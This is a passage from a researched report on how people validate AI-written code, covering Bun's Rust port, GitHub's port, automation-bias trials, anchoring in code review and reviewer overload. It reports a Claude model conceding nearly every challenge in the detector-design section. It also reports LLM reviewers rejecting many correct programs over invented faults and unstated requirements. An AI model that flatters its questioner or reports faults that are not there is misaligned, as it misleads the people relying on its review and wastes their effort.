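Other critics doubted that the work was finished. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, noted on July 27 that Bun had gone 11 weeks without a release. The number of open pull requests from Bun's bot had risen from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days. He also argued that the cost must be far above the $165,000 Sumner gives for the model, which covers only the period before the merge and leaves out the test servers and other employees' time. Lockwood's figure of nearly $800,000 is a guess that assumes the work still cost $10,000 a day. But he is right that it took 11 days and $165,000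 to produce a version that passed its tests, and more than three further months to release it.

In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen lists the release dates that Sumner announced and missed, starting with July 7. The release came soon after Piirainen's complaint, more than six weeks after July 7. By then there were over 5,000 open pull requests, and Sumner had said that most new ones came from "Claude prompting Claude".

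Piirainen also argues that the number of "unsafe" blocks in the code undermines the reason for the port. These blocks allow operations that the Rust compiler can't verify. In July they held about 4% of Bun's Rust code, and 78% of them were a single line, usually passing data to or from a library in another language. The compiler's guarantees don't cover all of Bun, and a mistake inside an unsafe block can damage memory used elsewhere. Still, a reviewer looking for memory errors now has about 27,000 lines to start with, whereas the Zig code had nothing to mark which lines were dangerous.

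### GitHub's version of the same job

Several large companies rewrote major programs in 2026, which *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) attributes to AI changing the economics. The closest parallel to Bun is GitHub's port of the software that runs its Copilot coding agent, from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. Stephen Toub, who led the work, says in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) that GitHub couldn't have afforded a rewrite of this size before coding agents.

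GitHub advertised the port as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, considers this true only in a narrow sense. Toub led the project and agents wrote most of the code for about $120,000, but teammates reviewed the work and built the connections to other software. The port took about 14.5 weeks, nearly as long as Bun needed to get from its first Rust code to a stable release.

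GitHub also ported the software in stages. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the change went through 128 pull requests, with automated tests and human review, while the company kept shipping new versions. Working in stages lets people find a fault in one part before other parts depend on it, and makes it easier to tell which change caused the fault. Bun's developers had to look for the cause of each regression in a single merge of a million lines.

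Even so, GitHub's reviewers had 800,000 lines to read across 128 pull requests, an average of 6,250 lines per pull request. At the 125 lines an hour that Fagan allowed for preparation, one reviewer would have needed 50 hours for each. Jovanović notes that no human read all the code. GitHub kept the team in the process, but its members can't have inspected the code as Fagan meant.

### A design with no tests to run

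In April 2026 Charles Young, a physicist at the SLAC laboratory in California, used Claude to design a particle detector. The detector would be for FCC-ee, an electron-positron collider proposed for a new 91-kilometer tunnel near Geneva. Large collaborations normally design such detectors. *Considerations for an Integrated Detector Design at FCC-ee* (Young, 2026) describes how he asked the model for a complete design and then questioned it about one component after another.

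Young had no old detector to copy and no test suite to run. The closest thing to a test suite would have been a full computer simulation, which he didn't carry out, so almost all the checking depended on what he knew and thought to ask. He warns readers not to compare the result at face value with the established designs.

Young found many problems with the model's work. The model had chosen a device filled with liquid argon to measure the energy of electrons and photons. Young asked about the thickness of the cryostat, the vessel that keeps the argon cold. Its walls turned out to disturb the particles enough to cancel the device's advantage, and the design switched to crystals. For another component, the model picked an advanced gas detector where simple plastic bars would do. One of its estimates was off by a factor of two. It also proposed checking the coverage of an instrument that measures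 the collision rate by using the same events the instrument was meant to count.

The changes came from Young's questions, and the model rarely raised a concern that he hadn't. He writes that it "tends to share the questioner's blind spots", whereas a second physicist would have brought different ones. The model also conceded nearly every technical challenge, so its agreement was weak evidence that Young was right. When he later edited the report, again with AI help, he found inconsistent numbers and unsupported claims that he had missed during the conversation.

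The comparison with Bun is uneven. Young used an older model, Claude Opus 4, in an ordinary chat without web access, and he set up no adversarial reviewers. Some might have caught the factor of two. But if two reviewers had disagreed about the cryostat, he would have had no test to settle it and would have had to rely on his own judgment or a simulation that didn't exist yet.

### What Bun had that most projects lack

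Gergely names three conditions for repeating Sumner's result: a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely thorough test suite, and a willingness to spend a lot on the model without knowing how well it will work. Gergely thinks money matters least, since a smaller project or a cheaper model would reduce the cost. The engineer is harder to replace. Sumner had written the first version of Bun without AI, and could recognize a wrong translation because he knew what the original was for. Someone who asks a model for a program they could not have written is much less able to recognize its mistakes.

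The old program was at least as important. In *i shipped rust i cant write rust*, Danjou distinguishes a port from a rewrite from scratch, because a port restates decisions people have already made. Years of use had shown Bun's developers what users needed, and much of that knowledge was in the tests. Someone building a new product has to make such decisions and write the tests at the same time, often using the same model for both.

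An old program can also supply the right answers for cases that nobody has written a test for. Bun's developers used this method for version 1.4.3, which includes a port of a tool that checks TypeScript code for errors. The port passed all 51,210 official checks, but Sumner writes that for something so complex these "aren't enough". The developers also deliberately misconfigured 72 well-known projects, ran the old and new tools on them, and required every error message to match. Sumner's account of the main port doesn't mention such a comparison between the Zig and Rust versions of Bun.

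Bun's developers could also let some faults through, because volunteers and Anthropic's own products tried the new version for months before the stable release, and the developers could send out a correction whenever someone found a problem. A web page that fails to update is a nuisance. The maker of a medical device can't rely on its first patients to find faults, because a fault could injure them.

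A faithful port keeps the original program's mistakes, except those the new language rules out. The agents carried over an error in the old code for storing file names, which caused crashes once the lower limit made the error reachable.

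## Can the person who asked for the work check it alone?

Sumner and Young both checked a model's work themselves. Each caught serious mistakes and later learned of others he had missed. Two projects are too few to show how often a careful person misses a model's errors, but researchers can measure this by planting errors and counting how many a checker finds.

### Two kinds of misplaced trust

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output, or its silence, without enough scrutiny. People make errors of commission when they follow a wrong output, and errors of omission when they overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it. An engineer who approves the pump code with the counter that never resets makes an error of commission. The same engineer makes an error of omission if they never consider how long the pump takes to draw water, because the agent didn't mention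 it.

The idea comes from aviation, where psychologists in the 1990s studied how people rely on cockpit computers. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026), a paper about AI in safety engineering, cites a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick as early evidence. In a simulated flight task, people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid monitored their instruments less well than people with no aid. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to announce and followed its wrong instructions when other instruments contradicted them.

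### Physicians with flawed advice

Some of the best evidence on language models comes from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o as well as the usual medical references.

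Half of the physicians got the model's six recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of them. Three other physicians, who didn't know who had received which advice, then scored the diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

Physicians given the unchanged advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of gaps that fit the data) of 8.3 to 19.7. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unchanged advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted gap of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

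These averages cover all six cases, although only three had flawed advice. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the flawed cases was about 28 points. Consulting the advice was also optional, and about 70% of the physicians in each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarizes medical research. The rest can't have been misled by it, so the effect on those who looked was probably even larger.

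However, automation bias may not explain the whole gap. A physician who spotted a bad recommendation and ignored it had to solve the case unaided, and could still score lower than a colleague who had received a good one. The gap therefore includes both the harm from bad advice and the lost benefit of good advice, and the trial had no group working without a model to separate the two. The trial also doesn't show whether the training helped, since every physician received it, but 20 hours of it did not make flawed advice harmless.

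### A nudge that raised the scores

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and again three of the six contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. A control group saw only the recommendations, while the other physicians also got a nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that is meant to influence people without restricting them.

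The nudge had two parts. First, the researchers told the physicians how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, to give them a rough idea of how far to trust it. Second, the researchers put an accuracy rating and a colored traffic light next to each recommendation. They got these ratings by averaging the judgments of three language models from different families.

Physicians who got the nudge scored 7.6 points higher than the control group, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be large or barely noticeable. The trial can't separate the effects of the nudge's two parts. If the traffic light produced most of the benefit, the physicians may have learned from three other models which cases to doubt, rather than becoming more vigilant in general.

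An engineer could copy the method by having other models rate each part of a change and then reading the low-rated parts closely. This would direct attention only to errors that the other models detected. A high rating on a faulty part might even make the engineer less careful than having no rating.

### What changed error detection and what did not

The physician trials varied the advice or its presentation, while *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) varied the conditions under which people did the checking. The researchers asked 2,784 people in the United States, recruited online, to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves to control the errors.

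Each participant saw ten tables, one at a time, and decided whether the suggested figure was correct. The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong, to create an early impression of the AI. The researchers scored only the other seven, four of which were wrong. Participants judged about two-thirds of those seven correctly. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have scored 43%.

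| Factor | What the researchers compared | Effect on checking |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to AI | People with more and less favorable views of AI | Skeptics missed fewer errors and were more accurate, but rejected more correct figures |
| Early impressions | First three suggestions all right or all wrong | No meaningful effect |
| Workload | Having to type in the right figure after rejecting one, or not | People who had to type missed more errors but rejected fewer correct figures, so accuracy did not fall |
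| Incentives | A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth, or no bonus | No meaningful effect |

Attitude to AI predicted performance better than anything else the researchers measured, including age and sex. They measured attitude in a survey a week earlier, which fewer than half of the participants took. Because they couldn't assign attitudes at random, the skeptics may also have differed in some other way that made them better at the task. Beck and colleagues worry that AI researchers, who tend to think well of AI, may overlook errors when they themselves evaluate AI systems. The same concern applies to an engineer who has chosen to replace a team with a model, because few skeptics would make that choice.

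Surprisingly, three wrong suggestions in a row didn't make people more careful, but participants spent only about nine minutes on the ten tables, which is too short to say much about habits. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) covers a longer period, using 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from AI agents. As these reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and they wrote 22% fewer comments on particular lines. In the same projects, approval of pull requests written by people fell. The reviewers may have become careless or learned that most of the agents' changes were fine, but approval rates alone aren't enough to tell which.

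The result on workload matters to engineers because rejecting a model's code means explaining the problem, waiting for a new version and reading it again, perhaps with a deadline approaching. Beck and colleagues propose that one group judge the suggestions and another correct them. An engineer working alone can't divide the work this way, but can list every problem before asking the agent to fix any. The agent then does most of the correcting, though the engineer still has to reread the code.

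The bonus was small and only one participant in ten could win it, so the result is weak evidence about an engineer whose reputation or business depends on the work. The participants may also have been trying hard already, and some of the errors may have been too difficult for them.

Participants caught some kinds of error much more often than others. They caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes, such as a changed digit, and about 77% of the figures that came from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of the errors when they had to apply the definitions printed on the screen to see that a figure was wrong. In one table, the suggested figure was correct but looked wrong to anyone without specialist knowledge, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly.

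Comparing two numbers is much easier than knowing which number should be there, as with the pump's five seconds. The low figures for the harder errors may reflect missing knowledge more than trust in AI. No group extracted the figures without suggestions, so the researchers couldn't separate the two explanations.

### Starting from the model's list of hazards

In these experiments, people judged an answer in front of them. Engineers also have to look for what is missing. Safety engineers list a system's hazards, the ways it could cause harm, before deciding how to protect people and equipment. If they leave a hazard off the list, they may never design protection against it.

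Suppose a model drafts a hazard list for a pump and includes a dry well, an overheated motor and a broken flow meter. The engineer checks each entry, corrects one and approves the list. But the list omits that a stuck switch could keep the pump running until the tank overflows and floods the electrical cabinet. An engineer writing the list from scratch might have found this hazard by thinking through a day at the site, but this engineer was busy checking the model's three entries.

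Psychologists call this anchoring: a first answer pulls later judgments toward itself. Siddique argues that a model's draft narrows an engineer's thinking in four ways:

- The draft's categories influence what the engineer thinks of as a hazard.
- Checking the listed hazards takes time away from looking for others, because it is a limited job with visible progress.
- An engineer who thinks of a hazard that the model left out may doubt it for that reason.
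- Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may allow less time for the whole analysis.

Siddique then turns the argument into a formula. In simplified notation, the model finds a share q_AI of all the hazards, and the engineer working alone would find a share q_h. After reading the model's list, the engineer keeps only a fraction r of that ability. If the engineer never deletes a real hazard from the model's list, together they find:

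Q = q_AI + (1 − q_AI) × r × q_h

The last term is the engineer's contribution, which can come only from hazards the model missed. Siddique supposes that the model finds 65% of hazards and the engineer alone would find 85%. Each of the four effects reduces the engineer's ability, so r is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.10. The pair then finds 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85, or about 68% of hazards, well below the 85% the engineer would find alone.

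Siddique calls these numbers illustrative and asks other researchers to measure the real ones. The outcome depends on r: with the same 65% and 85%, the pair does as well as the engineer alone when r is about 0.67. So the model's list helps overall if reading it reduces the engineer's ability to find other hazards by less than about a third.

The paper also compares other ways of dividing the work. If three engineers and a model each list hazards independently and someone merges the lists, they find an estimated 88% of the hazards. If one engineer makes a list first and then asks the model what is missing, the estimate is 90%. These figures deserve little weight, because the formula for merged lists can give impossible results. With one engineer instead of three, it gives 84%, which is less than the 85% that the engineer finds alone, even though merging can only add hazards.

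Still, the advice to write one's own list first doesn't depend on the formula, because a draft that the engineer hasn't seen can't influence them. Of the arrangements in the paper, this one suits a person working alone particularly well because it needs no second engineer.

### Anchoring in code review

There is some measured evidence of anchoring among programmers. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports an experiment in which 29 professional developers reviewed small programs containing problems the researchers had planted. The developers started some reviews from scratch, some from a review by GPT-4, and some from a review that listed every planted problem, which the researchers had written but presented as a model's work.

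Developers who started from scratch reported a median of 50% of the planted problems. Those who started from GPT-4's review also reported 50%, although that review already contained 42% of them on average. If they had searched as well as the first group and added their findings to GPT-4's, they should have reached about 71%, assuming their misses were unrelated to the model's. They seem to have found only about one in seven of the problems GPT-4 missed.

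This calculation is rough because it mixes a median with an average, and the problems that GPT-4 missed may also have been harder for people to find. But the developers' comments support the same conclusion. Developers starting from scratch commented on 484 different lines in total, compared with only 371 for those starting from GPT-4's reviews. The second group mostly stayed near the lines that the model had flagged, and kept about four-fifths of its points. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) reports that such reviews led expert developers to find more minor problems, but did not help them find more of the serious ones or save time.

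Developers who got the complete list usually reported everything on it. Anchoring does little harm when the model's list is complete, so people would miss less with a better reviewer than GPT-4. But the developers couldn't tell whether their list was complete. An engineer reviewing an agent's change can't tell whether the agent's own comments on it are complete either, and would do better to read the code before the comments.

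### When programmers know that a model wrote the code

An engineer working with an agent at least knows where the code came from, and programmers believe this makes them more careful. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners and found that 65% start with less trust in AI-written pull requests than in human-written ones. About 61% said they require more evidence before approving them. If doubts remained, 44% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19% for a human-written one.

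What programmers do is less clear. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all of the code, but labels attributed some passages to a language model. Each passage had a label for only some participants, so the researchers could isolate its effect.

Participants looked at labeled passages for longer, up to 60% longer for one 25-line passage. But their eyes jumped just as far between points, which suggests that they didn't read more closely, though many had said they reviewed the labeled code more thoroughly. They may have thought harder about each point without looking at more points. The researchers planted faults in the files to make the task realistic but didn't count how many the participants found, so the study doesn't show whether the extra time helped.

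The labels also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and some participants checked the code against it. This is a reasonable way to find out whether a model did what someone asked. It works less well for the person who wrote the prompt, who is unlikely to notice that they asked for the wrong thing.

Other experiments have had mixed results on whether such labels matter. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), 385 developers decided whether to accept proposed revisions labeled as human or AI. Rahman and colleagues report that the labels had no statistically supported effect, but that developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. They also describe a laboratory study by Tang and colleagues, in which 28 students checked and repaired code from a language model. Telling the students where the code came from increased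 some kinds of checking and improved their performance.

Programmers can also be biased against AI, and rejecting code because of who wrote it is no better a check than accepting it for that reason. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, asked 111 master's students and 14 professionals to choose between two fixes for each of four real security flaws. They then told participants that a person had written one fix and a model the other, although models had written both. Most participants ignored this information, but some switched to the supposedly human fix, and a few said that authorship was the reason.

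The experiment closest to self-review may be one by Perry and colleagues, which Rahman and colleagues also summarize. Its 47 participants did security-related programming tasks, some with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code than the others and were more confident that it was secure. Like a lone engineer, they were judging code they had asked for. But the study dates from 2023, before today's coding agents, which may well write safer code. The participants' misplaced confidence is the more lasting concern, because someone who is sure the code is secure has little reason to ask anyone else to check it.

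### Does knowing the system protect an expert?

Engineers who review their own agents' work can object that most people in these experiments were unfamiliar with what they were checking. The physicians did not know the patients, who were fictitious, and the online recruits had no experience of emissions reporting. Sumner, by contrast, knew Bun well enough to recognize the stubs. The 31% result supports the objection, since people in that study mainly missed errors that took an understanding of the subject to spot.

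Some programmers compare the model to an intern whose work a more experienced colleague reviews. Depierre (2026), in *Reviewing AI Code Is Not A Viable Argument*, rejects the comparison, mainly because nobody can carefully read as much code as a model writes. The comparison is also weak because a senior engineer usually knows more than an intern about every part of the job, while the pump engineer may know far more than the model about the site but far less about the programming language. The pump engineer could spot a wrong assumption about the well and still approve a memory error.

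Expertise helps only if the expert looks in the right place. The physicians in Pakistan were qualified to diagnose patients, but many did worse when the advice was wrong. The developers who started from GPT-4's reviews could find problems by themselves, but found few that the model hadn't already listed. Young, also an expert, overlooked inconsistent numbers until he edited his report.

An engineer reviewing work they requested also has to question their own requirement. The physician trials and the emissions experiment didn't test this, because the participants hadn't written the request. An engineer who knows the system will catch a mistake like the five seconds only if they know about the eight seconds and think of them at the right moment.

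The exact percentages from medicine and data checking are unlikely to hold for engineering, because engineers can run what they are checking. A physician reading a written case can't try a treatment, but an engineer can start the pump on a test bench and watch it shut down. This should expose many wrong outputs that look right on the page. It helps less with omissions, because someone has to think of a situation before they can test it. An engineer who only tested with the pipe full of water would never see the start-up problem.

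Engineers can also take more than the few minutes per case that the physicians had. But the researchers planted errors in about half of the items, and a good agent may be wrong much less often. After approving 50 correct changes in a row, an engineer has little reason to expect a fault in the next one. The aid in the flight experiment was also nearly always right.

A direct test would have engineers write requests for systems they know well and let an agent produce the code, with some known faults in it. These engineers would review half of the changes, and colleagues would review the rest. The pump's owner knows the site but already believes the five seconds is right, while a colleague without that belief may never have seen the well. It isn't obvious which of them would ask about the start-up.

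## Can human colleagues keep up with the review?

A colleague reviewing the pump code might ask where the five seconds came from, but only if they have time to read it properly. If one engineer with an agent produces several times as much code as before, a second person has to read several times as much to check it as thoroughly. Company records and surveys suggest that reviewers are already struggling after much smaller increases than Bun's.

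### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company gave its engineers a year to double the number of pull requests each of them merged, using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests. By April 2026 each active developer was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The company's total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer had doubled.

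| Share of pull requests with | At first | By April 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| A review by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without any comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| A review by a model | about 19% | about 84% |

People commented on more pull requests than before, even though the percentage with a human comment fell. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end, so the number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65. But the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

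The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month and approved about twice as many without comment. Reviewers may have had nothing to say about those changes, so silent approval doesn't prove careless reading. However, the median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so one would expect reviewers to find more to discuss.

There was no sign of a collapse in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the model reviewers caught what people no longer did, or the lost human reviews had rarely caught anything serious enough to undo. He and colleagues can't tell which, because these measures miss code that will be hard to maintain and defects that nobody has noticed yet.

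AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. They didn't go through more rounds of revision, which suggests that they were mostly waiting for someone's attention. The 400 open-source reviewers in *Habituation at the Gate* commented less as they gained experience with agents' code, and the median time before they reviewed a change rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5.

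### Three times as many lines at Meta

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports similar growth. In one year, significant lines per change merged by a person rose by 105.9%, and changes per developer rose by 51%. If both figures describe the same kind of change, each developer produced about 3.1 times as many lines (2.06 × 1.51). Agents accounted for over 80% of the growth in the number of changes. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, though Adams and colleagues don't say by how much, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

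Meta responded by merging some code changes without human review. Its system, RADAR, excludes sensitive code, estimates each change's risk of causing an incident, and usually has a language model read the change. If the model flags any sign of risk or rates its confidence below 8 out of 10, the change goes to a person. RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000.

Developers later reverted changes that went through RADAR a third as often as other changes, and the RADAR changes caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. This suggests that Meta can identify many changes that don't need a colleague's time. It doesn't show that the model reviews as well as a colleague, because RADAR picks changes that look safe, and those should cause fewer incidents even if nobody reviews them.

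### What reviewers say has changed

Newman and colleagues interviewed and surveyed code reviewers at a large software company, evidently Microsoft, where Newman was an intern and the other authors work. They first interviewed 24 developers, most of whom had unusually heavy review loads. In July and August 2026, they surveyed a random sample of people who had recently commented on code and received 2,590 usable responses, about 9% of those invited.

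Of those asked, 62% said they had found it difficult to keep up with reviews over the previous six weeks, and 18% disagreed. Compared with the time before authors used AI, 56% found it harder to keep up and 22% found it easier. Other comparisons with that time come from about 240 to 320 people each:

| What reviewers encountered | More often now | Less often now |
|---|---:|---:|
| A change that was too large | 60% | 13% |
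| An author who couldn't explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| Doing a less thorough review than they wanted | 47% | 19% |
| Pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |
| Code that looked right but was subtly wrong | 40% | 26% |
| Too little evidence of testing | 34% | 34% |
| Code that broke the project's conventions | 33% | 34% |
| The same kinds of mistakes in many changes | 24% | 32% |
| Replies or revisions that didn't address their comments | 24% | 31% |
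| A description that lacked necessary context | 20% | 47% |

The last five rows suggest that AI hasn't made everything worse. Reviewers reported no clear change in testing or unconventional code, and they saw fewer repeated mistakes and poor descriptions. The interviewees were gloomier, perhaps because they reviewed more code and some worked on old programs whose conventions agents often missed. The percentages show how many people noticed a change, not how big it was, and they depend on people's memories of working without AI.

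Authors who can't explain their changes are a particular problem for validation. One interviewee described asking an author why they had done something and hearing, "AI just did this and I left it like that." In the pump example, if the author doesn't know where the five seconds came from, the reviewer has to work it out or let it pass. A well-written description is little help if the agent wrote it and the author can't answer questions about it.

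People also seem to be learning less from review. Among respondents, 62% agreed that their exchanges with authors now felt less like mentoring, and 19% disagreed. One interviewee complained of being "just a pass through back to these LLMs". On whether review had become less useful for keeping up with how the code works, 43% agreed and 38% disagreed.

On the positive side, 71% said their reviews had shifted toward bigger questions, such as a change's design and purpose. Several interviewees credited AI with clearing away the small problems first. The shift could make reviewers more likely to question the five seconds, but some of it may reflect a lack of time to read the details. Among respondents, 44% said authors also discuss designs with reviewers less before writing the code, while 20% disagreed. Colleagues may therefore have settled some of those bigger questions earlier in the past.

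### Why AI review hasn't cleared the backlog

In Newman and colleagues' survey, 82% of reviewers had used AI for review, and most of those used it at least half the time. Most respondents said AI had improved the quality of their reviews (78%, versus 4% who said it had made them worse) and made them faster (68%, versus 11% who said slower). But those who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who had never used it.

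AI can speed up each review and still leave reviewers further behind. If each review takes 30% less time but twice as many changes arrive, total review time rises by 40%.

The correlation doesn't show that AI review adds to the load either, because people with the most to review have the most reason to try it. One interviewee wrote a review agent after realizing that reviews could otherwise fill eight hours a day. Suppose one developer reviews 10 changes a week without AI, and another reviews 40 with a tool that cuts the time per change by a quarter. The second developer still spends three times as long on reviews and will probably report more difficulty, even though the tool helps. Asking the same person to compare the present with the past doesn't solve this, because the number of changes grew over the same period.

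A company could measure how AI review affects the backlog by giving it to a random half of its reviewers and comparing how many changes were left waiting. It should also plant some known defects, because reviewers could clear the backlog by approving everything. Opinions about quality are a poor substitute for this test. In the same survey, 46% said that at least half the time they used AI review, they worried that they hadn't looked closely enough themselves, and the experiments on anchoring suggest that this worry has some basis.

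### Agents that review their own code

Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...*, reports on a survey of 377 people in the United States and Europe by the publisher LeadDev. Of the respondents, 47% said their organizations rely on coding agents to review code that those agents wrote, and 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software.

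CodeRabbit, an AI code review company, sponsored the survey and benefits if readers believe that human reviewers are overwhelmed and that agents shouldn't check their own work. The records from Meta and the company with the doubling target support the complaint about volume, but they don't show how often agents review their own code, so the 47% figure deserves more caution.

Even if the figure is right, people may also be checking the same code. In the survey, 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it. It is less clear how carefully they read it, since 58% said reviewers understand the code's purpose but not every detail, and 11% said reviewers mostly check that it runs and passes its tests.

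Kerner also reports that if one agent wrote a change, another reviewed it and an automated system merged it, 48% of respondents would hold the person who requested the change accountable. Only 14% would hold the person who approved it accountable. A colleague who expects someone else to take the blame has less reason to hold up a release.

### What developers say helps

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* proposes that AI can help or harm software depending on the team's expertise and how it organizes review. Newman and colleagues asked which changes to that organization had helped. Respondents marked the strategies they had used or seen others use, and picked the two most helpful. These are some of the results:

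| Strategy | Used or seen | In top two |
|---|---:|---:|
| Expect authors to review their own change before submitting it, by hand or with AI | 41% | 27% |
| Tell reviewers more about the author's purpose and decisions | 36% | 26% |
| Write down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
| Have managers encourage or reward review | 27% | 16% |
| Require a change to be ready, for example by passing its build, before anyone reviews it | 41% | 15% |
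| Block changes above a certain size or complexity | 18% | 11% |
| Assign more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% |
| Offer training or sessions for sharing knowledge and tools | 12% | 10% |

These are opinions about what helped. Newman and colleagues didn't measure whether teams that used a strategy missed fewer defects. The ranking also favors strategies that more people had come across. Training ranked near the bottom, but nearly as many people put it in their top two as had come across it.

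Among strategies that involve AI, respondents gave the highest rank to having authors run an AI review before asking a colleague. This saves the colleague from pointing out obvious mistakes and might force authors to understand their own changes. It also moves work back to the person who asked for the code. That person may hold the same wrong assumptions the code is based on, so this step can't replace the colleague's reading.

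Much of this advice is old. Houck points to a 2016 Microsoft study of 911 developers, in which the top three problems included the size of changes and the difficulty of understanding why they were made. Only 26% of the developers said they always wrote a detailed description.

Meta is now trying to supply the reason automatically. Maddila, Rashik and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Code Review to Code Critique* that people can't keep reviewing AI-written code line by line. Their system works out what the developer wanted, partly from the conversation with the agent. It separately summarizes the finished code in plain language, compares the two, and points reviewers to the riskiest parts. For the pump, the summary might say that the controller adds up zero readings over the whole day, and the engineer would see that the agent had misunderstood. But the system compares the code with what the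 developer wanted, so it would accept the five seconds if the developer had asked for that.

Companies can also give reviewers more time. At the company that doubled its output, the average developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44. As a rough estimate, if every change had the median length and a colleague read at the 125 lines an hour that Fagan allowed for preparation, reading one developer's work would have taken about 6 hours a month before the increase and about 22 hours by April 2026. The true figures are probably higher, because a few very large changes add a lot of reading.

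An employer could pay for 22 hours a month, though that would use up some of the time AI had saved. But at the same speed, one colleague on the Bun project would have needed about four years of full-time work to read the million lines that Sumner's agents produced in 11 days. A second person could have read only a small part of the code, and would have had to choose which part.

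## How often is a model right when it reviews work?

A model can read all million lines of a program like Bun, which no colleague could do in time. But the engineer gains little if the model approves faulty code, or if it rejects so much good code that the engineer ignores its reviews.

### Two error rates behind one score

A reviewer's missed-defect rate is the share of faulty items it passes, and its false-rejection rate is the share of correct items it rejects. People often combine the two into a single accuracy figure, the share of all items judged correctly, but that figure can be very misleading.

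*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case from the Chinese technology company Tencent. A scanning tool there produced 433 bug warnings, and developers found that 105 were real and 328 were false alarms. LineVul, an older machine-learning model, judged 76% of the warnings correctly by calling every one a false alarm, so it missed all 105 bugs.

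The two errors also have different consequences. If a reviewer approves the pump code with the counter that never resets, the operator's pump stops for no good reason. If the reviewer rejects correct pump code, the engineer spends an hour looking for a fault that isn't there.

### Rejecting correct programs

To measure both rates, researchers need correct and faulty versions of the same work. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) used more than 700 pairs of short programs from three public collections. The programs in each pair shared a written requirement, and one was labeled correct and the other faulty. Five models saw one program at a time, without tests, and had to say whether it met the requirement.

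Jin and Chen tried three prompts. The first asked only for a yes or no, the second also asked for an explanation, and the third told the model to explain any "no" and then fix the program. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, averages the results across models and collections. With the first prompt, the models rejected 41.9% of the programs labeled correct. With the third, they rejected 60.7%, while their missed-defect rate fell from 11.5% to 7.9%. In the worst case, the share of correct programs that OpenAI's GPT-4o rejected in one collection rose from 36% to 88%.

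The models' reviews included reasons for 4,190 of these wrong rejections. In 48% of them, the reason was a supposed error in the program's logic, often with no example of an input that would make it fail. Another 14% relied on a requirement that nobody had stated, 13% cited a supposed error at a boundary, such as "less than" where the code needed "at most", and 12% were based on a misreading of the requirement. Few reasons concerned style or speed. Most of the reported faults weren't real, and a developer would have had to check each one to find that out.

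### A replication that checked the answers

In November 2026 Farrag repeated the experiment with six newer models from six companies, using the same programs and prompts. When asked to explain and fix, the models rejected 20.3% of the programs labeled correct, a third of the original figure under the same scoring method. The settings and the software used to access the models had also changed, so Farrag can't say how much of the drop came from better models.

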